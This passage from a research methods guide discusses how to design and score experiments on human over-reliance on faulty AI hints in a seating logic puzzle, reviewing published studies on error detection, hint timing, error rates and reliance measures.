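| "Anna and Ben take seats 3 and 4, because Cara and Eve both have to sit before them." | WW | The reason applies clue 2 to Eve as well as Cara | Reread clue 2, or complete the order and check clue 4 |
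| "Eve takes seat 1, because she has to sit to the left of Dan." | RW | The reason leaves out clue 4 | Complete the order and check clue 4 |
| "Dan takes seat 5, because Anna has to sit at the other end." | WR | The reason is false, though the seat is right | Read clue 2 |
| "Anna and Ben take seats 2 and 3, because Eve cannot sit next to Cara and so has to come after them." | RR | Nothing | |

A hint that gives a false reason for a true conclusion can't be used to measure over-reliance from final answers, because following it leads to the right answer. It could be useful for studying whether people read the reasons at all.

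The codes also don't show how hard an error is to find. The hints about Dan in seat 1 and Eve in seat 1 share a code, although the Eve hint takes far more work to refute. Researchers should also record which clue exposes the error and how many people the participant has to seat before finding it.

Some hints fit more than one label. The hint about Dan draws an invalid conclusion, but it also leaves out clue 5. Tyagi and colleagues list "incomplete information" under wrong premises, even when the information given is accurate, so one person might code this hint RW and another WW. Two people should code the hints independently and settle their disagreements before the study starts.

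### Why omissions are hard to spot

*Critical or Compliant?* compared how often people notice different types of error, using flawed explanations of moral judgements rather than hints in puzzles. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict that the behaviour was or wasn't morally acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

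The researchers used 400 situations, each with one verdict that matched the label in an existing dataset and one that didn't. They gave each situation an explanation that was either sound or had one of three faults. An omission removed a step that the verdict depended on. A contradiction made one sentence conflict with an earlier one. A hallucination added a plausible detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

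| Explanation | People who reported an error | Mean agreement (1–7) | Mean trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The first row matters because some people report an error even when there isn't one. Compared with sound explanations, omissions raised the rate of error reports by about 24 points, while contradictions and hallucinations raised it by more than 50.

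Park and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to notice an omission they have to think of what should have been there. They may also fill in the missing step themselves because it seems too obvious to mention. In that case, some of the "missed" errors may have been explanations that readers found complete enough. Moral arguments routinely leave things unsaid, and it isn't always clear when that counts as a mistake.

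Some people also apparently took a verdict they disagreed with as evidence that the reasoning was bad. When the verdict matched the dataset's label, 4% reported an error in a sound explanation, compared with 27% when it didn't match. Similarly, a puzzle participant who has already worked out that Eve sits in seat 4 might reject "Eve takes seat 1" whatever reason comes with it.

These percentages don't transfer directly to logic puzzles. The participants answered a direct question about errors, which probably made them look harder. The omissions also removed a step without changing the verdict. A similar omission from the correct hint in the seating puzzle would give "Anna and Ben take seats 2 and 3, because Eve has to come after them", which is incomplete but still leads to the right answer. To mislead participants, the writer has to leave out a clue and also change the conclusion to one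 that the remaining clues allow, such as "Eve takes seat 1". The hint then contains a false claim that the participant can test.

A puzzle also gives people a short, numbered list of every clue a hint could leave out, so someone who goes through the list will notice if the hint skipped clue 4, for example. Omissions may therefore be easier to find in puzzles than in moral arguments, at least for people who check. They are still worth including, because Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in explanations that six current models wrote unprompted.

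### Making the hint fit

A hint with a subtle error can still look strange if it doesn't fit what the participant has done so far. "Anna and Ben take seats 3 and 4" makes sense once Dan is in seat 5, but a participant who has already put Eve in seat 4 may reject the hint just because it conflicts with that entry. A correct hint will also look wrong to someone whose own entry conflicts with it, such as a participant who has wrongly put Anna in seat 3.

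The simplest solution is to start everyone with Dan already in seat 5 and give the hint before they fill in anything else. This makes the puzzle easier, so the researcher has to pilot it in that form. Alternatively, the program can choose a version of the hint that agrees with the participant's entries. This is more natural, but the hints participants get will then depend on how well they are doing. To deal with this, the researcher can write a correct and a faulty version for each situation and choose between them at random.

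Correct and wrong hints should also have the same tone. Park and colleagues wrote their explanations in three tones: hedged ("might", "possibly"), confident ("definitely", "obvious") and a neutral one in between. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms rather than more missed errors. Tone can still change the result, so if wrong hints sound more certain than correct ones, the researcher won't know whether tone or correctness made the difference.

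The faulty hint should be longer than the correct one on about half the puzzles. The faulty hint about Anna and Ben has 18 words and the correct one has 22. Participants wouldn't notice this difference on one puzzle, but they might if the correct hints were always longer.

Danry and colleagues checked that their honest and deceptive explanations didn't differ significantly in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. These are sensible checks, but with only 28 explanations of each kind per set, a statistical test can miss a noticeable difference. It's better to compare each correct hint with its faulty partner and report how much they differ.

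### What gives a fault away

Participants can sometimes reject a hint without looking at the clues, for example because its explanation contradicts itself. Some explanations in the study by Kim and colleagues, which tested final-answer advice, had this flaw. The 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants received no feedback on whether they or Theta had been right.

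People gave the same wrong answer as Theta 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent, and 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions seem to have made some people doubt the answer, but most still gave it.

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. The contradictions happened to appear in the explanations for three questions and weren't assigned at random, so those questions may have differed in other ways. The researchers had also deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Many people would therefore have given the wrong answer without Theta, so the 69.7% doesn't mean that seven in ten people were persuaded by an explanation that contradicted itself.

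An irrelevant explanation can also make a wrong hint easier to spot. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, 1,192 people rated whether 20 headlines or trivia statements were true, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation. About half of the AI's feedback was deceptive. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than deceptive verdicts alone, but they were less persuasive when the reason didn't support the verdict. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), which summarizes the later published version with nearly 600 participants, describes these weaker explanations as unrelated to the headline.

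This evidence concerns beliefs about news and trivia, where people often can't check the facts on the spot and may have only the logic of an explanation to judge by. In a puzzle they also have the clues, so an irrelevant reason could either make them distrust the hint or lead them to reread the clues to see where the reason came from.

Hint writers can easily create both problems by accident. With Dan in seat 5, "Anna and Ben take seats 3 and 4, because Eve has to come after them" is inconsistent because it leaves no seat for Eve. "Anna and Ben take seats 3 and 4, because Dan has to sit at an end" gives a true reason that has nothing to do with where Anna and Ben sit. A participant could reject either hint without noticing that the seats are wrong. In an experiment about checking clues, the reason should be relevant and, if accepted, should lead to the conclusion. The Anna-and-Ben hint about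 Cara and Eve meets both requirements, because its only fault is the false claim about Eve.

Removing every inconsistent or irrelevant reason makes the faulty hints more convincing than many real mistakes. Danry and colleagues filtered their explanations this way because they wanted to measure deceptive explanations at their most persuasive. Researchers who do the same can't treat their over-reliance rate as an estimate of the rate with an ordinary assistant. If they want to know how much inconsistent or irrelevant reasons help people spot faulty hints, they can add such reasons to a random selection of those hints and compare the results.

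### When participants question a hint

If the assistant looks like a chatbot, some participants will argue with it. They may ask why Eve has to sit before Anna, or whether clue 4 rules the hint out. A live model might then admit the mistake, defend it or make a new one, and the researcher would no longer know what advice each person received.

Kim and colleagues saw some of this in a smaller study before their main experiment. Sixteen people answered questions with the real ChatGPT, then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as telling it that it was wrong. People gave the same answer both times in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three, they changed a wrong answer to a right one. In two of those three, ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time, so the improvement may have come from a change in its advice rather than from better checking.

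In the main experiment, participants could write a follow-up question but never received a reply. This kept the advice the same for everyone while recording when people wanted to know more. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of participants wrote a question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 27.6% if it had one. Participants in a puzzle study may therefore question hints that include reasons less often than hints that only give an instruction.

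Ignoring a question would seem strange in a chat, so a puzzle study needs scripted replies. None of the experiments described here tested such replies, but the following would suit the faulty hint about Anna and Ben:

- If the participant asks why, the assistant repeats the reason in different words: "Cara and Eve both come earlier in the row than Anna."
- If the participant asks whether it is sure, or tells it that it is wrong, it answers: "That is my suggestion for this step. You can use it or leave it."
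- If the participant mentions a particular clue, it gives the same neutral answer and doesn't discuss the clue.

The assistant shouldn't admit the error, because that would reveal which hint was faulty. It also shouldn't insist that the hint is right, because that would add pressure that the other participants didn't experience. Its first reply shouldn't add new information either. For example, saying that Cara and Eve fill seats 1 and 2 would show that they sit side by side and draw attention to clue 4.

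Correct hints need similar replies, or participants could identify the wrong hints by questioning every hint. For the correct hint about Anna and Ben, the reply to "Why?" could be "Eve would be next to Cara if she came before Anna." Even with good scripts, a vague answer will start to look evasive when the assistant repeats it. Offering only two buttons, "Why?" and "Are you sure?", limits this problem but makes the assistant less like the ones people normally use. The program should record every challenge, since it suggests that the participant doubted the hint, even if they later followed it.

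### Testing the hints before the study

The first check is that each hint contains the intended error and no others. A program can check the conclusion, and two people who didn't write the hints can check the reasoning. Park and colleagues had two people review 120 of their edited explanations, 40 for each type of fault. The reviewers confirmed the intended error in 95.8%, found an extra error in 3.3%, and judged 97.5% coherent.

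Language models can help with this review, but their performance depends on the instructions. When Park and colleagues asked a model only whether an explanation contained an error, it detected 31% of the omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three error types, it detected 79%, and the false alarm rate on sound explanations stayed at 20%. When they told it to look specifically for missing premises, it detected 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the sound explanations. A model given a clear list of error types can be a useful extra check, but its judgment shouldn't be final.

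Next, the researcher tests whether the hints look plausible. People who are good at these puzzles but haven't seen this one read it with Dan already in seat 5, then see either the correct or the faulty hint. They have about ten seconds to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely a competent assistant would be to give that hint. They don't know how many of the hints are wrong. They then solve the puzzle, which confirms that they understood it. If the faulty hint scores much lower than the correct one, it looks wrong even before anyone has had time to check it.

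The pilot group that judges whether claims are true can also check the full hints for errors, without a tight time limit. For each hint, they report whether it is faulty and which clue shows this. They should see correct hints too, because otherwise someone could score perfectly by calling every hint faulty. If 75% report an error in the faulty hint and 20% report one in its correct partner, the 55-point difference is a better measure of detection than the 75%. Asking for the clue helps separate people who found the error from people who guessed. For the Anna-and-Ben hint, the researcher should accept either clue 4 or the answer that no clue puts Eve before Anna.

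With 30 people per hint, an observed detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 points. That is precise enough to identify hints whose errors almost everyone or almost nobody can find. As with the puzzles, the researcher should choose the cut-offs in advance. A reasonable rule would be to keep a faulty hint if its average plausibility rating is within one point of the paired correct hint's and at least 60% of the people looking for errors can identify what is wrong.

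"Dan takes seat 1" will probably fail the plausibility test, but a few hints like it are still useful. They show how many participants accept advice without reading the relevant clue, as long as the researcher reports them separately from the subtle hints. If a hint looks plausible but few people can refute it even when they look for an error, the writer can fix it by making the puzzle smaller or choosing an error that a participant can expose after seating fewer people.

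## Deciding when hints appear and how many are wrong

The researcher has to decide when each participant sees a hint and how many hints will be wrong. Both decisions can change how carefully people check the hints, so two studies with the same puzzles and hints could report quite different rates of over-reliance.

### Three ways to deliver a hint

The assistant can show a hint with the puzzle, after the participant's first answer, or only on request.

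Showing the hint from the start gives the simplest comparison between groups, but researchers can't tell which participants would have solved the puzzle alone. People may also anchor on an early hint, meaning that it steers their reasoning because they saw it first.

The two-stage design shows what each participant could do alone, but giving a first answer may change how people treat the hint. A participant who has already put Eve in seat 4 has more reason to doubt the hint "Eve sits in seat 1" than one who hasn't answered yet. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found signs of this when people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right about 92.5% of the pairs. One experiment compared showing the AI's answer beside the photographs with showing it only when it contradicted the participant's first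 answer. People followed the delayed advice less often and rejected wrong advice with more confidence, but they also rejected more correct advice, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answering first, because everyone who saw the delayed advice had just disagreed with it.

People also tend to keep their first answers even when they doubt the advice or themselves. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the errors researchers had planted in its output. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence of whether the person noticed the error.

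Asking for a full answer before a step-level hint creates another problem, because the participant has already finished the puzzle when the hint appears. The researcher can avoid this by first asking only about the step the hint covers. For example, with Dan in seat 5, the participant says where Anna and Ben sit, sees the hint about them, and then completes the row.

If hints appear only on request, some people may never see one. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help apparently never did. Those who lost 0.1 points per hint made 6.67 requests on average, and those who lost 0.18 points made 3.33, although this difference could be due to chance. People also want different amounts of help. When *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) asked people who had solved puzzles unaided what help they would have liked, one wanted only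 a few hints because they "take away the satisfaction of solving". Another wanted the AI to take over the whole puzzle when they got stuck.

Asking for the AI's answer may also change how people use it. Participants in another experiment by Kokje and colleagues followed the AI's verdict more often when they had requested it than when it appeared automatically. When they requested a percentage showing how similar the faces were, they followed the AI less.

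A researcher who uses hints on request should decide at random, before the puzzle starts, whether its hint will be right or wrong, and then compare everyone assigned to each version, including those who never ask. Comparing only the people who asked against the no-hint control group would mix the effect of the hint with differences in skill and patience. Including people who never ask makes the measured effect smaller. If 60% of people ask and the wrong hint causes extra errors in 30% of them, the error rate across the whole group rises by only 18 percentage points.

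Showing hints automatically is probably the best way to find out whether people catch faulty ones. If the researcher also wants to classify individuals, a random half of the participants can answer before seeing a hint. Comparing the two halves would show whether answering first makes people more critical.

### No hint, a correct hint and a faulty hint

The minimum comparison uses the same puzzles in three versions, rotated across three groups of participants.

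| Group | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No hint | Correct hint | Faulty hint |
| B | Correct hint | Faulty hint | No hint |
| C | Faulty hint | No hint | Correct hint |

Each group sees every version, and each puzzle appears in every version, so an unusually hard puzzle or able group can't produce the result by itself. The program then shuffles the order of the puzzles for each person.

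The seating puzzle shows why the no-hint version is necessary. Suppose a participant without a hint overlooks clue 4. Three orders fit the other clues, and two of them put Anna and Ben in seats 3 and 4, as the faulty hint in the previous section does. If the participant picks one of the three at random, they will give a wrong answer that matches the hint two times in three. (For the hint "Eve sits in seat 1", it would be one time in three.) If 30% of people overlook clue 4, about 20% will appear to have followed a hint they never saw.

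Clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) likewise chose the wrong treatment 50% of the time when given inaccurate AI advice, but they also chose wrongly 38% of the time when working alone.

The correct hints show whether people distinguish good advice from bad. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed 75.3% of an automated aid's correct manoeuvre recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones, so they were noticing at least some of the errors. The 56.6% alone could also have come from people who accepted a little over half of all advice without looking at it.

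If participants answer twice when they get a hint, they should also answer twice when they don't. Some people correct themselves on a second look, and without that comparison the researcher would credit the hint with the improvement.

A hint on one puzzle may affect how people solve the next, although the rotation assumes it doesn't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, once the AI help ended, people who had been offered the cheaper hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who had never had hints. The groups were about equally accurate, and people who had been offered the more expensive hints were not slower. Balancing the order helps with such effects. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), in which a chatbot gave people misinformation, varied whether they worked with or without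 it first. A separate group that never sees a hint is safer still, because its results can't contain any carry-over.

### How many hints should be wrong

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave eight maths puzzles to 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. The puzzles came from a competition for younger pupils and required reasoning as well as formulas. Each appeared with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. The wrong solutions were genuine ChatGPT errors. The researchers had tried several puzzles and kept errors that looked trustworthy at first. The pupils therefore saw complete solutions with reasoning rather than hints.

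Before the puzzles, 19 pupils read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. For each puzzle, pupils first said whether they would use ChatGPT's recommendation. If they declined, they chose from four other answers.

Pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations and declined 28.5% of the correct ones. All but two pupils adopted at least one wrong recommendation. One wrong solution gave an object's weight as −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils adopted it.

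The literacy text did not significantly reduce over-reliance, which was 48.7% among pupils who read it and 55.9% among the others. It raised under-reliance from 19.1% to 36.8%. With so few pupils, the null result is weak evidence that such texts don't work. The 95% interval for the difference in over-reliance, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from about 27 points lower to 13 points higher, so the text could still reduce over-reliance substantially.

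The study had no group without AI, so we can't tell from the 52.1% how many errors the advice caused. As a rough guide, pupils who declined wrong advice chose the right answer in 22 of 69 cases (32%), while guessing among four answers would give 25%. If the pupils who adopted wrong advice were no better at the puzzles, most of them would have answered wrongly anyway, and the stricter definition would not count those cases as over-reliance.

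The way pupils declined advice also affects the under-reliance figure. When a pupil declined ChatGPT's answer, Puppart and Aru removed it from the list of options that followed, to stop pupils from declining automatically. So when ChatGPT was right, a pupil who declined in order to work alone could not choose the correct answer. A puzzle study should let people reject the hint and still give the same answer as the hint.

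A 50% error rate provides a lot of data, since each pupil faced four wrong recommendations in a short session. But people who notice that an assistant is wrong half the time have good reason to check everything. If only 5% of hints are faulty, 20 puzzles yield one faulty trial per person. To collect 300 faulty trials with 20 puzzles each, a researcher needs 300 people at a 5% error rate, 75 at 20% and 30 at 50%. (Ten decisions by one person also tell the researcher less than ten decisions by different people.)

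Rare errors are probably harder to catch. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites earlier research in which highly accurate automation increased automation bias, making people less able to notice its failures. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment by Carragher and Hancock in which people adjusted their reliance to an AI's accuracy without being told what it was. In their own earlier experiment, Kokje and colleagues kept the real accuracy the same and changed only what they told participants, who followed the AI more when the stated accuracy was higher. None of this evidence comes from logic puzzles, but the actual error rate and what participants are told about it will probably both affect the result.

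Studies differ in what they tell participants about the AI's accuracy. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) truthfully told people that its AI was right 85% of the time. It added that the AI might miss images that look easy to humans, so that one bad recommendation would not destroy their trust. A warning can also make people look harder for errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93.0% of warned participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. For a puzzle study, a neutral sentence such as "The assistant can make mistakes" is honest without giving an error rate, and every participant should see the same sentence.

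The rotation in the table makes half of the hints wrong, but the researcher can lower this share by adding puzzles that always have a correct hint. With 20 puzzles, six could rotate, so that each person gets two without a hint, two with a correct hint and two with a wrong one. If the other 14 always have correct hints, 2 of each person's 18 hints are wrong, or 11%.

To test how the error rate affects reliance, the researcher can randomly assign people to an assistant that is wrong on either one puzzle in ten or one in two. A fair comparison between the two groups uses the same faulty hint on the same puzzle, at the same point in the session. Otherwise the groups would also differ in which errors they saw.

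### When the first wrong hint should come

An early error may make people suspicious for the rest of the session. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) tested this with 111 people who reviewed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each labeled by a simulated AI that got 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five pictures, they rated their trust from 1 to 7.

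Among people who had studied entomology, those who saw the errors first trusted the system less on average. Eleven of these 27 people said they never came to trust it, even though every label in the later part was correct. Order made no detectable difference among novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy either way. Participants in a puzzle study may react more like those who had studied entomology, since the clues let them find errors themselves, but nobody seems to have tested this.

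Most assistants don't make all their mistakes in one block. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, used a single error among 14 images. It came first, last or at a random point, and a control group saw no error. The 364 participants imagined screening images for military threats or for content harmful to children. Freel and colleagues report that both the timing and the severity of the error affected trust. But they asked about trust only after the last image, so an error at the end was also freshest in people's minds. Their study and the insect study measured trust rather than whether people caught particular errors, so they give only indirect evidence about detection.

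Feedback makes an AI's errors more likely to affect the next trial. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that when people trusted an AI's prediction and it turned out worse than their own, they trusted it less on the next trial and made larger errors. The increase in their errors was clear among people who learned the outcomes, but without feedback the estimated increase was smaller and its 95% interval just included zero. This is another reason not to show solutions between puzzles.

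Random order doesn't prevent early errors. If four of 20 hints are wrong and placed at random, about half of the participants will meet a wrong hint within the first three puzzles. By then, some will have learned to distrust the assistant, while others will have seen only correct hints.

One solution is to give everyone correct hints first. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues also studied the first failure after a run of correct automation. This design measures how people respond to an assistant they have some reason to trust, so its results may overstate how often new users would follow the same error.

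In a session of 20 puzzles, the first faulty hint could come at puzzle 5, 10 or 15, chosen at random for each person, so that everyone gets at least four correct hints first. The puzzles in these positions should also vary from person to person. The researcher should report responses to the first faulty hint separately, because anyone who catches it has effectively been warned about later hints.

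### Advice given step by step

Giving only one hint per puzzle avoids the risk that later hints can expose an earlier error. Suppose the assistant wrongly says "Eve takes seat 1" and later gives the correct hint that Anna and Ben take seats 2 and 3. With Dan in seat 5, only seat 4 remains for Cara, which breaks clue 2, so a participant could discover the problem just by trying to use both hints. If the later hints instead follow from the error, the next one will put Cara in seat 2, beside Eve, which makes it easier to see that clue 4 is broken.

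*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when people can see an AI's intermediate steps. The 233 participants checked factual claims that the AI had split into three smaller facts each. To judge a claim about a trade agreement, for example, they had to check whether it was a treaty, why it was created and who had joined. Participants gave a first verdict using documents from Wikipedia, saw the AI's verdict, and then gave a final one.

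The AI was wrong about three of the ten claims. For each of these, one or two of its answers about the smaller facts were also wrong. He and colleagues selected these errors from real mistakes by language models instead of writing their own.

The control group judged each claim as a whole and saw only the AI's final verdict. A second group also saw the AI's three steps and its answer to each. A third group judged the smaller facts themselves before seeing the AI's answers, and a fourth did the same and also rated how useful each document was. The table shows how often participants' final verdicts matched the AI's, a score from 0 to 1 for keeping a correct first verdict when the AI was wrong, and average accuracy on the three claims with wrong advice.

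| What participants did | Agreed with the AI | Kept a correct verdict | Right despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the final advice | 80% | 0.73 | 34% |
| Also saw the AI's steps | 83% | 0.47 | 24% |
| Judged each step before seeing the AI's | 75% | 0.65 | 34% |
| Judged each step and rated the documents | 72% | 0.46 | 32% |

Showing people the AI's steps made them more likely to give up a correct verdict for a wrong one. Having them judge the steps first mostly removed this effect, but they still did no better than the control group on the misleading claims and were less accurate overall (66% against 71%). Having them rate the documents as well increased mental load and made results worse. So the benefit that He and colleagues report for working through the steps appears mainly in comparison with seeing the steps passively.

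People who judged the smaller facts more accurately made better use of correct advice, but they were no better at keeping a correct verdict when the AI was wrong. Doing well on the individual steps of a puzzle may also not protect someone from a wrong hint. The evidence is limited because skill wasn't randomly assigned and only three claims had wrong advice.

The order of events also differs from a puzzle with hints. In this experiment, people judged a step before they saw the AI's answer to it, whereas a hint usually arrives before the participant has worked out the step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) is closer in this respect, because its AI wrote a plan before a draft, and the researchers planted errors in the output for three of five projects. But participants reviewed writing, and no clues determined the right answer.

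*Trust and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Visual Problem Solving* (Valbjörnsson, 2024), a student experiment, tested wrong advice on matrix puzzles, the reasoning task most similar to the seating puzzle. It gave 25 people 12 puzzles with eight options each. Participants answered, read a message of about 40 to 60 words that argued for one option, and then answered again. The message was right or wrong and sounded confident or unsure, with each combination appearing on a quarter of the trials. Valbjörnsson calls this "intermediary" feedback because it came between the two answers. The message gave a complete answer rather than a hint about one step.

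Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 80% even though half of the messages were wrong. The paper doesn't report the change separately for right and wrong messages, so the wrong ones may have misled many people while the right ones helped even more. No group answered twice without a message, so some of the gain may come from answering a second time. Participants became more confident after 42.7% of the correct messages and 26% of the wrong ones. How confident the message sounded made little difference, but Valbjörnsson found it hard to convey confidence through wording alone, and 25 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

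The paper contradicts itself about trust. According to the results section, people with better first answers trusted the AI more, but according to the discussion, they trusted it less. Neither version can support a claim until someone checks the data. The participants' comments are more useful for planning a hint schedule. One participant found the AI "consistently wrong" at the start and began to double-check answers that matched the AI's, and another decided during the first few puzzles that it was unreliable. Several people liked having patterns pointed out, which is some reason to test partial hints.

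No published experiment seems to combine planted errors like these with step-level hints in a deductive puzzle.

### Scripted hints or a live model

The simplest way to deliver a planted error is to prepare every message beforehand, so that everyone meant to see a particular error sees it in the same words. Puppart and Aru used screenshots of real ChatGPT output. Valbjörnsson had GPT-4 write the messages in advance, then displayed each one after a delay of two to five seconds.

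At the other extreme, the researcher can let people use an ordinary chatbot and wait for errors. This has the problems described earlier and also produces little data. In Kim and colleagues' small study with the real ChatGPT, only 13 first responses were wrong, and participants' final answers agreed with nine of them.

A live model with hidden instructions, like Shaw and Nave's chatbot, lies between the two. For the seating puzzle, the instructions could contain the faulty hint about Anna and Ben. The model can answer questions that a script wouldn't cover, but it might also give the right seats or mention clue 4. If it withdraws the hint whenever a participant objects, the most skeptical participants will get better advice than everyone else.

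The researcher therefore has to check what the model actually told each person. The log should contain the hidden instructions, the model version and settings, every message with its time, and the seats the participant had filled when it arrived. A program can compare the seats named in each message with the intended hint. Two people who don't know how the participant answered can then check the reasons and sort each conversation into one of four categories:

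- The model gave the intended error and no other.
- It never gave the intended error.
- It gave the intended error and added another.
- It gave the intended error and later withdrew it.

Correct hints need the same check because a live model can get those wrong too. The paper should report how often each hint arrived as intended.

Dropping the conversations that went wrong can bias the result. If skeptical people are more likely to make the model withdraw its error, dropping them leaves a more trusting sample and raises the over-reliance rate. The main analysis should keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, whatever the model told them. A second analysis can look only at the conversations that went as planned.

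Before the study, the researcher should run each puzzle many times with typical questions, including a direct objection based on clue 4. Even if the model gives the intended error in all 100 test conversations, it could still fail to do so about 3% of the time. The researcher should repeat the test if the provider changes the model.

A script is better for a first experiment, because if a live model failed to give the wrong hint, that would be hard to distinguish from a participant catching the error. A smaller group can solve the same puzzles with the live model, to test whether people treat hints differently when they can discuss them.

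## Scoring reliance on the wrong hints

Suppose 100 people see the faulty hint that Anna and Ben take seats 3 and 4, and 50 of them submit an order with Anna and Ben in those seats. Some of the 50 might have made the same mistake without the hint, and others might have made it before the hint appeared, so a score of 50% may overstate how many people over-relied on the assistant. Researchers have several scores that deal with this in different ways.

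| Score | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty hints followed | Faulty trials where the final answer contains the hint's claim ÷ all faulty trials | Whether people would have given that answer anyway |
| Switch rate | Trials where the person changed to the hint's claim ÷ trials where their first answer differed from it | Whether the first answer was any better |
| Accuracy lost | Share correct in the no-hint control − share correct with a faulty hint | Which people the hint misled |
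| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice | How people respond to wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice | How people respond to right advice, and anyone whose first answer was wrong |

The scores can differ a lot even for the same people. Suppose the 100 participants said where Anna and Ben sit before they saw the hint. Twenty already put them in seats 3 and 4, 60 correctly put them in seats 2 and 3, and 20 put them somewhere else. After the hint, 24 of the 60 who had been correct and 6 of the 20 who had put them somewhere else switched to seats 3 and 4, and nobody else changed their answer.

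The share of faulty hints followed is then 50%. The switch rate is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Relative self-reliance is 36 out of 60, or 60%, so 40% of the people who started with the right seats gave them up. If 60% of a control group also got the seats right, accuracy fell by 24 points. All of these figures are correct, so a paper that reports "over-reliance" needs to give the formula it used.

People can often agree with wrong advice they haven't seen. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets of decisions between two options, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous. They simulated having a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, break the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was wrong, the second person still chose the same answer as the AI 53% of the time. People and AI systems often find the same cases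 difficult, so the rate at which people agree with wrong answers may be a poor measure of the AI's influence.

The switch rate avoids this problem by leaving out people who already agreed with the advice, but it counts a move from a right answer to a wrong one the same as a move between two wrong answers. Relative self-reliance distinguishes these two cases. It is used alongside relative AI reliance because someone who ignored every hint would keep all their right answers and score 100% on self-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues note that Schemmer and colleagues treat the two as a two-dimensional measure.

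### Scoring one step

These scores are established for final-answer advice, but a hint about one step allows more detail. If the program records every seat a participant fills, the researcher can calculate three rates for each faulty hint:

- **Entered:** the share of people who put the hint's claim into the grid after seeing it.
- **Undone:** the share of those people who removed it before submitting.
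- **Kept:** the share of everyone shown the hint whose submitted answer contains the claim.

Suppose 65 of 100 people who start with only Dan in place put Anna and Ben in seats 3 and 4 after the hint. Fifteen of the 65 later move them, and the other 50 submit answers with them still in those seats. The entry rate is 65%, the undo rate is 15 out of 65, or 23%, and 50% of the submitted answers contain the hint's claim.

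The share that kept the claim applies an established measure, the share of advice followed, to one claim instead of a whole answer. The entry and undo rates are adaptations that still need testing. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend similar measures for chatbots generally, because people often accept one part of a response and reject another. They suggest measuring how often people accept each part and how their reliance changes over a conversation, but they did not test these measures.

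Participants may enter a hint's claim just to test it, so entering it doesn't necessarily show over-reliance. A careful participant might put Anna and Ben in seats 3 and 4, see that Cara and Eve end up side by side, and take Anna and Ben out again. Only the later undo separates this person from someone who accepted the hint without thinking. Participants who undo the claim may still fail to solve the puzzle, so the researcher should report how many of them solved it.

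The control group needs the same records. People without hints also try wrong seats, and if 25% of them put Anna and Ben in seats 3 and 4 at some point, the hint doesn't explain the whole 65%.

### When a warning only makes people reject more

A study should score responses to right advice as well as wrong advice, as the following invented example shows. In a two-stage experiment, participants get wrong advice after 120 right first answers and right advice after 80 wrong first answers. Another group gets the same puzzles with a warning that the assistant makes mistakes.

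| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept after wrong advice (of 120) | 78 (65%) | 96 (80%) |
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice (of 80) | 56 (70%) | 40 (50%) |
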